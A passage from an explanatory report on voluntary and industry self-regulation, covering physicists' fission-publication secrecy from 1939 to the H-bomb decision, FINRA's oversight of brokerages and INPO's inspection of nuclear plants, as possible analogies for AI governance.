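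The French turned down the proposed secrecy pact within a few days. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. His team thought bombs were many years away and wanted to be first, partly to raise money for research on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A news agency had also wrongly reported that the Washington physicists had already announced the French discovery. In his last cable, Joliot-Curie wrote that his opinion was "to publish now".

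This was a collective action problem. The Americans would hold back if the French did, but neither side was willing to let the other publish first. After Joliot-Curie refused, George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, decided to release the American papers. He had also heard that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and took this as a sign that the secret was out, but it was Szilard who had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

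On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and both countries began official research.

Weart's view that Szilard came "within an inch of success" is probably too generous. The pact left out the Germans, who had discovered fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves, although few laboratories anywhere were equipped to do it. It was also private and had no end date, unlike the biologists' moratorium of 1974.

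### Gregory Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans continued to publish. A letter that Szilard had drafted for Albert Einstein led President Roosevelt to appoint an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard asked Briggs to do something about secrecy, and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists whose careers would suffer if they couldn't publish. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In 1984 the British health minister took much the same approach in wanting doctors to regulate IVF.

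Until then secrecy had depended on persuading one author at a time. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs, but agreed when Pegram asked. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would itself fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

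Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, replaced these favours with a system. He sat on a division of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and there he proposed a committee to screen papers before publication. The government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes how it worked:

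1. A journal editor who had doubts about a paper sent a copy to Breit, or to the main committee's chairman, the mathematician Luther Eisenhart.
2. Breit usually posted it to the members of his uranium subcommittee, who gave their opinions on whether to publish.
3. He told the editor the result. The committee let harmless papers through and showed sensitive ones only to a few people working on the subject.

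Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The main committee covered every field of military interest. Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed no agreement from abroad and dealt with a limited number of editors instead of every physicist. An author who disagreed had few other places to publish. But the war mattered most. By June 1940 France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the large radiation laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

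Nobody was legally required to obey the screening, but Briggs, a federal official, sat on Breit's subcommittee. Weart's description of the screening as the work of physicists alone, with no government participation, is therefore true only of its legal basis. Who else could see the papers depended on personal trust. In a telephone interview recorded in *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), Breit recalled leaving Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him. Breit also had trouble over Hans Bethe, later a leading bomb designer, whom someone in a high position considered unreliable.

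While Breit was still setting up the system, the *Physical Review* published an important letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley on June 15, 1940. They had made element 93 by hitting uranium with neutrons, which was the first step in Turner's route to plutonium. They hadn't seen the connection with fission, and a system that relies on an author or editor having doubts will miss papers like theirs. Breit also couldn't do anything about the hundred or so articles on fission that had come out by October 1939.

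In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Soviet intelligence also had evidence of the Western projects, so the letter was not Stalin's only warning.

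### Did the secrecy mislead Germany?

The best-known claim that the physicists' secrecy mattered concerns Fermi's unpublished measurement of neutron absorption in graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made the same measurement, got a much higher figure, and concluded that graphite would absorb too many neutrons. The Germans relied on heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

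The figures make the claim look plausible at first. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, here in millibarns, and a lower number is better for a reactor. Fermi's figure for carbon was 3.0, and Bothe's was 7.5, give or take 1. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. If Bothe had seen Fermi's result, he would have had a reason to look for a mistake.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the German wartime reports and found that Bothe's main problem was impure graphite. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, and was less pure than any graphite that Fermi's team considered. Modern data give the German graphite an absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purest American grade. Fermi's figure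 of 3.0 was also too low for the commercial graphite he used, probably because of errors in his method.

The Germans also found the boron without American help. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected it in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. In February 1942 a German army review acknowledged the impurities but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany was short of the coke that graphite is made from, and needed what it had for steel. The Americans also had trouble getting pure graphite, until a Pennsylvania firm turned out to be using unusually clean petroleum coke. They then gave graphite the highest wartime priority.

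Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, also considers the experiment well designed and carried out, although its result was wrong. An earlier warning might have led the Germans to look for boron sooner, but it would not have given them cleaner coke. Park and colleagues think the choice of heavy water was reasonable in the circumstances. The secrecy therefore probably withheld a useful clue but did not decide the outcome. Katja Grace, in a study of Szilard that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, rated his success as limited or ambiguous at best.

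### From voluntary secrecy to the army's

In June 1940 Roosevelt placed the Uranium Committee under a new National Defense Research Committee, which began paying for the research that autumn. Also in June, Briggs dissolved a technical group that included Szilard and Fermi, who had helped raise the alarm. He feared a congressional inquiry if the government spent a lot of money on the advice of foreigners and the project failed.

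From 1942 the army ran the bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, and told each worker only what they needed to know. Breit's committee still formally existed in June 1945, but it had little to screen because most physicists had gone into war work. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

After the war the physicists wanted to publish the papers they had withheld. In March 1946 John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, prepared to publish 18 of them, including two on the discovery of plutonium. Richard Tolman, who had led the army's declassification committee, told him that a paper belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor was legally obliged to consult anyone. He added that a prudent man would ask first, since the Espionage Act might apply. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News,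 2024) reproduces the letters. Many of the papers appeared that April. Four months later Congress took away most of the discretion that authors and editors had over publishing such work.

### Two bills and the Atomic Energy Act

The War Department wrote the first bill for peacetime control of atomic energy, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. The bill would have created a part-time commission, on which serving military officers could sit, to control atomic energy, and would have imposed long prison sentences for security breaches. May's committee held one day of hearings, and protests then forced it to hold a second.

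Scientists disagreed about the bill. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supported it at first, as did Fermi and Lawrence, largely because they wanted a law quickly. Szilard and many younger scientists at the project's laboratories opposed it because they feared permanent military control and expected the army's secrecy rules to cripple research. Most of them had never lobbied before. They set up associations at each site, joined them into what became the Federation of American Scientists, and sent members to Washington to explain nuclear physics to congressmen and reporters.

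They found an ally in Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy. His bill of December 1945 proposed a full-time civilian commission and would have let scientists share basic scientific information freely. President Truman came to favor civilian control and dropped his support for the May-Johnson bill.

In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information, and the mood in Congress changed. Legislators kept McMahon's civilian commission but added a committee of officers to oversee military matters. They also rewrote the section on information, changing its title from McMahon's "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" in the final Act.

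Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It put civilians in charge, as the scientists had wanted, by creating the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members were appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The AEC owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that made it, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

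They lost the argument over openness. The Act created a new category, Restricted Data, which covered almost all information on atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, and on using it for power. Such information was secret from the moment someone thought of it, and stayed secret unless the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers call this "born secret". Passing on Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.

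Breit's committee could ask an editor to hold a paper, but an author who refused risked only the anger of colleagues. The Act applied to everyone, including physicists who had never received government funding. It therefore reached much further than the funding conditions that NIH later put on recombinant DNA research. It also made information about fission secret by default, whereas papers on the subject had once been public unless someone objected.

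### The hydrogen bomb

The Act gave scientists a formal role through the General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine people whom the president appointed to advise the AEC on scientific and technical matters. Oppenheimer chaired it, and Fermi and Rabi were members. In its first years, the AEC usually took the committee's advice.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, years earlier than most American officials had expected. In response, Edward Teller, Lawrence and AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss pressed for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use a fission bomb to fuse hydrogen nuclei. Its power had, in principle, no upper limit. At the end of October the AEC asked the GAC for its opinion.

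The eight members who attended all opposed a crash programme, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They doubted the existing design and expected the work to take reactor capacity away from ordinary atomic bombs, but their argument was mostly moral and strategic. Six feared that the bomb could become "a weapon of genocide" and wanted the United States never to build it. Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed first inviting other countries to join in renouncing it. Glenn Seaborg, the absent ninth member, had written that, despite his reluctance, he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

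Three of the AEC's five commissioners also opposed a crash programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bomb, and so did McMahon, who had given the scientists their civilian commission and now chaired the congressional committee that oversaw it. Truman referred the question to the secretaries of state and defense and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. They met him for about seven minutes on January 31, 1950. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and announced the same day that the work would continue. In March he gave it the highest urgency.

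The GAC had expertise, legal standing and near unanimity, but it could not stop the decision or delay it by more than three months. Secrecy weakened it further. In 1945 the scientists had beaten the War Department by talking to newspapers and voters, but the GAC's report was classified until the 1970s. When Bethe wrote about the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American* that spring, the AEC demanded cuts and had 3,000 printed copies burned. In 1954 it withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, after proceedings in which his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges.

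There is a good case that the decision belonged to Truman. Whether to build a weapon depends on what an enemy will do and how much danger the public should accept, and nuclear physics answers neither question. Voters could also remove Truman but not Oppenheimer. Later evidence supports Truman on how the Soviet Union would have responded to restraint. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since before 1949, and Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or as stupidity.

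The case against Truman is mostly about how he made the decision. He consulted a small circle in secret and never put the Fermi and Rabi proposal to the Soviet government. The GAC was also right to doubt the original design, which did not work. The United States exploded a hydrogen device in November 1952 only because Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a different design in 1951. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the country could have waited for signs of a Soviet bomb and still caught up in time, because it already had a large stock of atomic weapons.

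York wrote with knowledge that nobody had in January 1950, and Sakharov's account makes it doubtful that an offer to Stalin would have worked. But Truman would have lost little by making the offer, and he could have continued research while he waited for a reply. He had the right to overrule his advisers, but he did so without finding out whether their alternative was available.

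## Stockbrokers and nuclear plant operators: two American industry bodies with a regulator behind them

Biologists, doctors and physicists worked out most of the voluntary rules described so far. In stockbroking and nuclear power, companies pay for an industry body that inspects them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear power plants, which must also satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). FINRA can end a broker's career, whereas INPO has no legal power and relies heavily on embarrassing chief executives in front of one another.

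### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

Congress set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, after the crash of 1929 exposed widespread fraud. The stock exchanges already disciplined their own members, but thousands of dealers traded "over the counter", or directly with one another and with customers, and many of them belonged to no exchange. The SEC would have needed a much larger staff to police them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers form associations that would register with the SEC and write and enforce rules for their members. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's part to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door, ready for use in the hope that it would never be needed.

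The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. Joining was voluntary, but the Act let members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other, so a firm that stayed out had trouble competing. In 1983, Congress required the firms that still hadn't joined to do so.

Congress also required the NASD, from 1975, to get the SEC's approval in advance for most rule changes, and let the SEC rewrite the NASD's rules on its own initiative. In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms, and the combined body took the name FINRA. Many large firms had belonged to both the NASD and the exchange, and had dealt with two rulebooks and two sets of examiners.

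FINRA (2026) counted 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives in 2025. The number of firms had fallen about 6 percent since 2021, mostly because small ones disappeared, and FINRA lists regulatory costs among the likely reasons. Large firms can spread the cost of compliance over more business, so even a sound rule may give them an advantage over small competitors.

### Who pays and who votes

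Taxpayers do not fund FINRA. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) lists planned operating expenses of $1.22 billion. About two-thirds of its revenue comes from fees based on each firm's income, trading volume and number of representatives. FINRA must file any fee increase with the SEC.

A regulator that depends on fines for income has a reason to impose too many. FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines, keeps fine money in a separate account, and does not count it when setting pay. Fines and other minor income came to $77.6 million in 2025, under 5 percent of net revenues, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

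FINRA's members may instead want it to spend too little. It returned $50 million of the fees it collected for 2024 and $100 million of those for 2025, and its operating budget for 2026 is about 10 percent smaller than the year before. FINRA attributes the surplus to heavy trading and the savings to a reorganisation. That may well be right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a regulator is spending less because it is efficient or because its members want less policing.

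FINRA's board has 22 seats. Eleven go to public governors, who may have no material business relationship with a brokerage or a self-regulatory organisation, ten to people from the industry, and one to FINRA's chief executive. Seven of the industry seats go to firms of particular sizes, including three to small firms, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). The public governors outnumber the industry governors by one but hold only half the votes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), which examines proposals to copy FINRA for frontier AI, reports a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that gradually change the board's priorities.

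### A rule, a sanction and an appeal

FINRA sends a proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then decides whether to approve it. A substantial change often takes a few months. If FINRA classes a change as minor or uncontroversial, it can take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it.

FINRA took the faster route on June 2, 2025, with a rule about expelling firms. It was responding to an appeals court decision from the previous November, which held that FINRA could not expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities through a fast-track proceeding before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. FINRA labelled the rule "noncontroversial", according to *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields. Although the rule concerned FINRA's heaviest penalty, it restricted FINRA itself, so brokerages had little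 reason to object.

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains the new timing. An expulsion now waits until the firm's deadline for asking the SEC to review it has passed or, if the firm does ask, until the SEC has finished. A contested case against a firm can go through five stages:

1. FINRA's staff investigate, often after a routine examination or a customer's complaint, and bring charges.
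2. A hearing panel decides the case. Its members can include people from other brokerages.
3. The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee within FINRA.
4. A firm that loses there has 30 days to apply to the SEC. If the penalty is expulsion, the firm stays in business until the SEC rules.
5. A firm that loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court.

Individuals can do much the same. Eric Smith founded a financial company in 1998 and ran it as chairman and chief executive. One of its subsidiaries was a FINRA member, but Smith himself never registered with FINRA. According to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026), he told the subsidiary's representatives to sell bonds using documents he had prepared, some of which contained false statements about the company's finances. Four investors put $130,000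 into the last offering. A routine examination and complaints from investors exposed his conduct.

FINRA ordered Smith to repay the $130,000 and barred him from working with any member firm, and the SEC upheld the decision. Smith appealed without disputing the facts, arguing that a private body could not discipline someone who had never joined it. On June 16, 2026, the Sixth Circuit appeals court rejected this argument because the statute also covers people "associated with" a member, and Smith controlled a member firm.

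The British Voluntary Licensing Authority had no such power over a clinic that ignored it. FINRA barred 187 people in 2025 and suspended another 235, but it expelled only one firm. The low number of expulsions is hard to interpret. Firms may be behaving well, the worst may close before FINRA finishes its cases against them, or FINRA may be lenient with the companies that fund it.

### The missing eighths

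The NASD's worst failure involved Nasdaq, a market it owned. Dealers there, called market makers, quoted one price at which they would buy a share and a higher one at which they would sell it. Customers paid the difference, called the spread, which compensated dealers for standing ready to trade. Competition should have kept spreads narrow.

Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers almost never used odd eighths for many of the most popular Nasdaq shares. They might quote a share at 20¼ or 20½, but not 20⅜. Without odd eighths, the spread could not fall below 25 cents. If this added 12.5 cents to the price a customer paid per share, an order for 1,000 shares cost $125 more.

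The Justice Department investigated and brought an antitrust case. Its complaint, in the Federal Register, specifies that under the dealers' convention, a dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more had to quote in even eighths. The department called this an agreement to fix prices.

The SEC spent more than 18 months on its own inquiry and listened to thousands of hours of taped conversations. According to the appendix to its 1996 report, traders testified that senior colleagues had trained them to follow the pricing convention, which they considered the "professional" way to trade. Some market makers harassed those who broke it. The SEC also found that the NASD had failed to enforce important rules against its market makers, including the requirement to honour the prices they quoted. NASD officials had information about the convention but did not act on it properly.

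In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which consented without admitting or denying the findings (SEC 1996). The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. It had already moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary that January, and it later sold Nasdaq. Thomas notes that the SEC also required more varied boards, with seats for the public.

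The people closest to this market had trained each other to treat the problem as good manners. It was outsiders who found it, by looking at published prices. The SEC had supervised the NASD for more than half a century and could have rewritten its rules at any time, but it hadn't noticed the problem. Once others had pointed it out, the SEC could use its powers to demand tapes and testimony and force a reorganisation.

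### Madoff and Stanford

Bernard Madoff had served as chairman of Nasdaq and sat on the NASD's board. When he was arrested in December 2008, he had been running an enormous Ponzi scheme for years, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. FINRA told senators in its *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that it or the NASD had examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years.

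FINRA had a partial excuse for missing Madoff's fraud, because he ran it through his investment advisory business and FINRA regulates brokerage, not advice. But a review committee appointed by FINRA's board and led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of Congress's audit office, found failings at FINRA itself. According to American Banker's *Finra Reforms Urged to Catch Scammers*, the committee found that staff had not fully examined transactions at Madoff's firm and had repeatedly failed to follow up tips about another financier, Allen Stanford, whose alleged fraud came to $7 billion. It also found that examiners lacked training on how far they could investigate, and that FINRA had no procedure for passing serious allegations up to senior managers.

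Investment Executive reported that the committee wanted FINRA to make fraud detection central to its examinations and to stop relying almost entirely on data from the firms themselves. FINRA set up a whistleblower office. Congress did not give it authority over investment advisers, and the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, thought any new authority should come with more transparency, according to Financial Advisor's *Finra Oversight Could Cost Investors*.

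The case supports direct government regulation less than one might expect, because the SEC also missed the fraud, even though it did have jurisdiction over investment advice and had received detailed warnings about Madoff.

### Alpine Securities and the Constitution

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has spent years arguing that FINRA's powers are unconstitutional. FINRA accused it in 2019 of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' money. In March 2022 a hearing panel ordered that Alpine be expelled from the industry, repay more than $2.3 million, and stop the conduct. Alpine sued that October. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that FINRA began a faster expulsion proceeding in April 2023, after concluding that the firm had violated the cease-and-desist part of the order more than 35,000 times.

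Alpine's main argument rests on a doctrine called private nondelegation. Under this doctrine, Congress may use a private body to help regulate, but it cannot give that body government power without an agency in control. The appeals court in Washington accepted a narrow version of this argument in its November 2024 ruling on expulsions. Expulsion closes a brokerage, so a later victory at the SEC might come too late to save it. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge in June 2025.

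One appeals judge, Justin Walker, would have gone further. He objected that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions, so FINRA acts alone until the SEC accepts an appeal. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* calls this ironic, because Walker had written earlier in the same case that the government controlled FINRA from start to finish.

FINRA is open to both complaints. If it is independent of the SEC, Congress may have given government power to a private body. If the SEC controls it closely, FINRA begins to look like part of the government. Its officers might then have to be appointed by the president, and its defendants might be entitled to the rights they would have against a prosecutor.

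On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private organisation subordinate to the SEC, which can overturn its decisions and change its rules. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her as writing that FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, began in 1939 "without any government intervention". This slightly understates the government's role, because Congress had passed the Maloney Act the year before so that such a body could exist.

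Dochtor Kennedy, whose firm represents brokers in similar disputes, told the same publication that SEC review is "symbolic at best" because the SEC depends on a record produced by FINRA's own process. Kennedy has clients to defend, but his objection still applies after Howell's ruling, because an agency can have full legal power to reverse a decision but lack the evidence that would lead it to do so.

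Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims. The eighth was that firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury. She held that Alpine would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). The jury claim may be the most dangerous for FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that the SEC could not seek fines for fraud before its in-house judges, because defendants were entitled to a jury. In Smith's case, most of the Sixth Circuit panel thought he "may well have been entitled" to one too, but the court did not decide the point because he had not raised it with the SEC. Another broker's challenge is before the Fourth Circuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026).

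Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal Howell's decision. As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have ruled on it or settled the jury question. For now, FINRA keeps its powers, apart from the new limit on expulsions.

### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but J. Samuel Walker's *Three Mile Island* calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear power regulation. (Walker was the NRC's historian, and grew up near the plant.)

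The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there closed off the leak in time. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. The industry had no reliable way to pass such warnings from one company to another.

Utilities founded INPO in December 1979, partly to do this. Jack Devanney, an outspoken critic of the NRC, points out in his blog that no law or executive order created it. But two months earlier, a presidential commission on the accident had called on the industry to set and police its own standards, and the companies had reason to fear what Congress or the NRC would do if they did not.

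They also had a financial motive. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one reactor costs more than the owner's insurance covers, the owners of all the others have to contribute, now up to a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". A utility with a perfect record could lose a large sum because of another company's carelessness. A second serious accident might also turn the public against nuclear power altogether.

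Nuclear plant operators faced a different collective action problem from stockbrokers. A broker who cheats customers may take business from honest competitors, but a badly run nuclear plant gained nothing at its neighbours' expense. Most utilities were regional monopolies in 1979, so they could tell each other about their mistakes and lend staff without helping a rival.

### Grades for chief executives

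Every two years or so, an INPO team spends about two weeks at each plant. Some members work for INPO, and others are operators and engineers on loan from other utilities. They watch people at work, review maintenance and training, and write a report for the plant's owner. INPO also grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO doesn't publish the reports or the grades, but its president has shown the heads of the utilities every plant's results at a yearly meeting. A chief executive whose plant had a poor grade had to sit among people who might have to help pay for an accident there. INPO's first two presidents, Eugene Wilkinson and Zack Pate, had both served in the navy's nuclear submarine force and were used to strict inspections.

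The grades have some financial effect through insurance. The utilities own a mutual company that insures their plants against damage, and it expects them to belong to INPO. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. The NRC requires plants to be insured, so a utility that left INPO could eventually put its licence at risk. In practice, INPO membership is only slightly more voluntary than FINRA membership.

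Insurance was not enough by itself, though. Plants already had it in 1979, and Thomas points out that neither insurance nor direct regulation prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Peach Bottom

INPO had to deal with a member that ignored it at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant on the Susquehanna River, which had two working reactors. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, an INPO study in December 1985 concluded that the plant's performance was still getting worse.

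The group's history also describes a strongly worded warning from Pate to the company's head. INPO had counted 431 shortfalls at the plant, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. Some operators were reading unauthorised material. Careless radiation control might spread contamination off the site. Pate predicted that nothing would improve until the company's head "personally acknowledge[d] the need" for change and told the organisation so.

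On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. Pate called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. Early in 1988 INPO took its complaints past the managers to the company's board of directors, and both the president and the chairman left that year. The reactors did not restart until 1989.

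INPO's record here is mixed. Before the shutdown, it had found the problem, put it in writing and correctly blamed senior management. But it kept the warning private, the company carried on as before, and the plant's neighbours knew nothing about it. INPO applied its strongest pressure after the NRC had closed the plant, when Philadelphia Electric was already losing money every day.

The NRC wasn't quick either. It had at least one inspector at every operating plant but no guidelines on when bad performance justified a shutdown. It had ordered some plants to close while leaving others with similar problems open. It could have acted on Peach Bottom sooner if it had taken INPO's findings as seriously as Pate did.

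### How much did INPO improve?

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to explain what had happened to the industry since Three Mile Island. He describes appalling safety practices before the accident and an extraordinary change afterwards, with INPO as a powerful force behind it. He calls its method "communitarian regulation", in which the utilities came to see themselves as a community with shared standards and were ashamed to fall short of them. Rees also thought that INPO needed the NRC, because a company that resisted its peers knew that this government agency could close its plant.

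Interviews are good evidence of why managers changed their behaviour but weaker evidence of how much safer the plants became, because the people who built a system tend to believe in it.

Plant performance improved a great deal. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce by running at full power all year. The American average was about 56 percent in 1980, 58 percent in 1985, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, according to federal energy statistics. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one in the early 1990s. Each shutdown stresses equipment and is a sign that something has gone wrong, so their frequency is a better measure of safety than output is.

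It is difficult to say how much of this was INPO's work. The NRC also introduced new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans after Three Mile Island. Operators gained experience, and some of the weakest plants closed. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialised in running reactors bought plants from local utilities. These companies had a strong reason to keep the plants online.

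The timing of the improvements does not show whether INPO or the NRC was responsible. Capacity factors hardly moved in INPO's first five years. Later changes may have mattered more, but plants were also shutting down in those years to install equipment that the NRC had ordered, which could have hidden the effect of better management. Emergency shutdowns fell earlier, which fits better with INPO having caused the improvement but is also consistent with the NRC having caused it.

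Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as economists have done for a chemical industry safety programme that only some firms joined. INPO probably helped, but nobody can measure by how much.

### When the regulator leans on the industry body

The NRC sometimes treated INPO's work as a substitute for its own. In 1982 Congress told the agency to set training requirements for nuclear plant staff. In 1985 the NRC decided that INPO's training accreditation programme was sufficient, and issued a policy statement instead of a binding rule. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 an appeals court held that Congress had intended the requirements to be legally binding. The NRC issued a regulation in 1993, and INPO continued to accredit the training.

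Critics saw this kind of deference as part of a pattern. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had no need to "buckle to industry pressure". It also quotes an NRC commissioner who accused his colleagues in 1985 of being hostile to their own mission. POGO chose quotations that supported its case, but they came from people inside the agency. If INPO works partly because utilities fear the NRC, then the NRC weakens both organizations when it relies on INPO to do the NRC's job.

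### Force and secrecy

FINRA and INPO solve the problem of compliance in different ways:

| | FINRA | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 3,184 brokerage firms, many in direct competition | The companies that run American nuclear plants |
| Why firms belong | Federal law requires it | Insurance, and pressure from other utilities |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion of a firm or a permanent bar on a person | Loss of membership, which endangers insurance |
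| Government's role | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | The NRC regulates the plants but does not supervise INPO |
| What the public sees | Rules, penalties and brokers' disciplinary records | Very little about individual plants |

Few industries could copy INPO's method. INPO has so few members that their chief executives can meet in one room, and each company can lose heavily from another's mistake. Shame would have little effect on the owner of a small brokerage who has never met the heads of the other 3,183 firms and may be planning to leave the business. FINRA needs legal power because its members have much less reason to care about each other.

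INPO's defenders argue that it needs secrecy because plant managers will admit less to inspectors if they expect a report to reach newspapers or lawyers suing the company. The argument is plausible. NIH's draft biosafety policy also relies on it, but only for near-misses, whereas INPO keeps its assessment of every plant confidential, even one close to disaster.

Public Citizen's energy project tried to change that in the 1980s by requesting INPO reports that the NRC held. INPO had given the NRC these reports voluntarily, on condition that it keep them private. In 1992 the full appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could withhold them, because freedom of information law protects commercial information that a company hands over voluntarily and would not normally publish. If the court had ordered their release, INPO might have stopped sharing its reports with the NRC.

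FINRA is more open. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history online for free, but FINRA's routine examination reports are private and freedom of information law doesn't apply to it. Outsiders can therefore count the people it punishes, but they can't easily find out whom it examined and took no action against. Madoff's customers could have learned that his brokerage was registered and regularly inspected, but that would have given them false reassurance.

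At a nuclear plant, secrecy harms people who never chose to deal with the company. Families near Peach Bottom did not know of INPO's warnings, so they could not respond by moving away, protesting or asking the NRC to act. Secrecy also prevents researchers from testing how well INPO works. With its old grades, they could check whether poorly rated plants went on to have more accidents, and whether a bad grade led to improvement before the NRC stepped in.

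## DNA synthesis companies: an industry screening protocol and the federal rules built on it

Companies that make DNA to order have had industry safety codes since 2009, but no federal agency can make all of them check what they sell and to whom. Stockbrokers and nuclear plant operators, by contrast, answer to a federal regulator as well as an industry body. The government published voluntary guidance for DNA companies in 2010, but it has mostly worked through their customers, later telling scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that do these checks.

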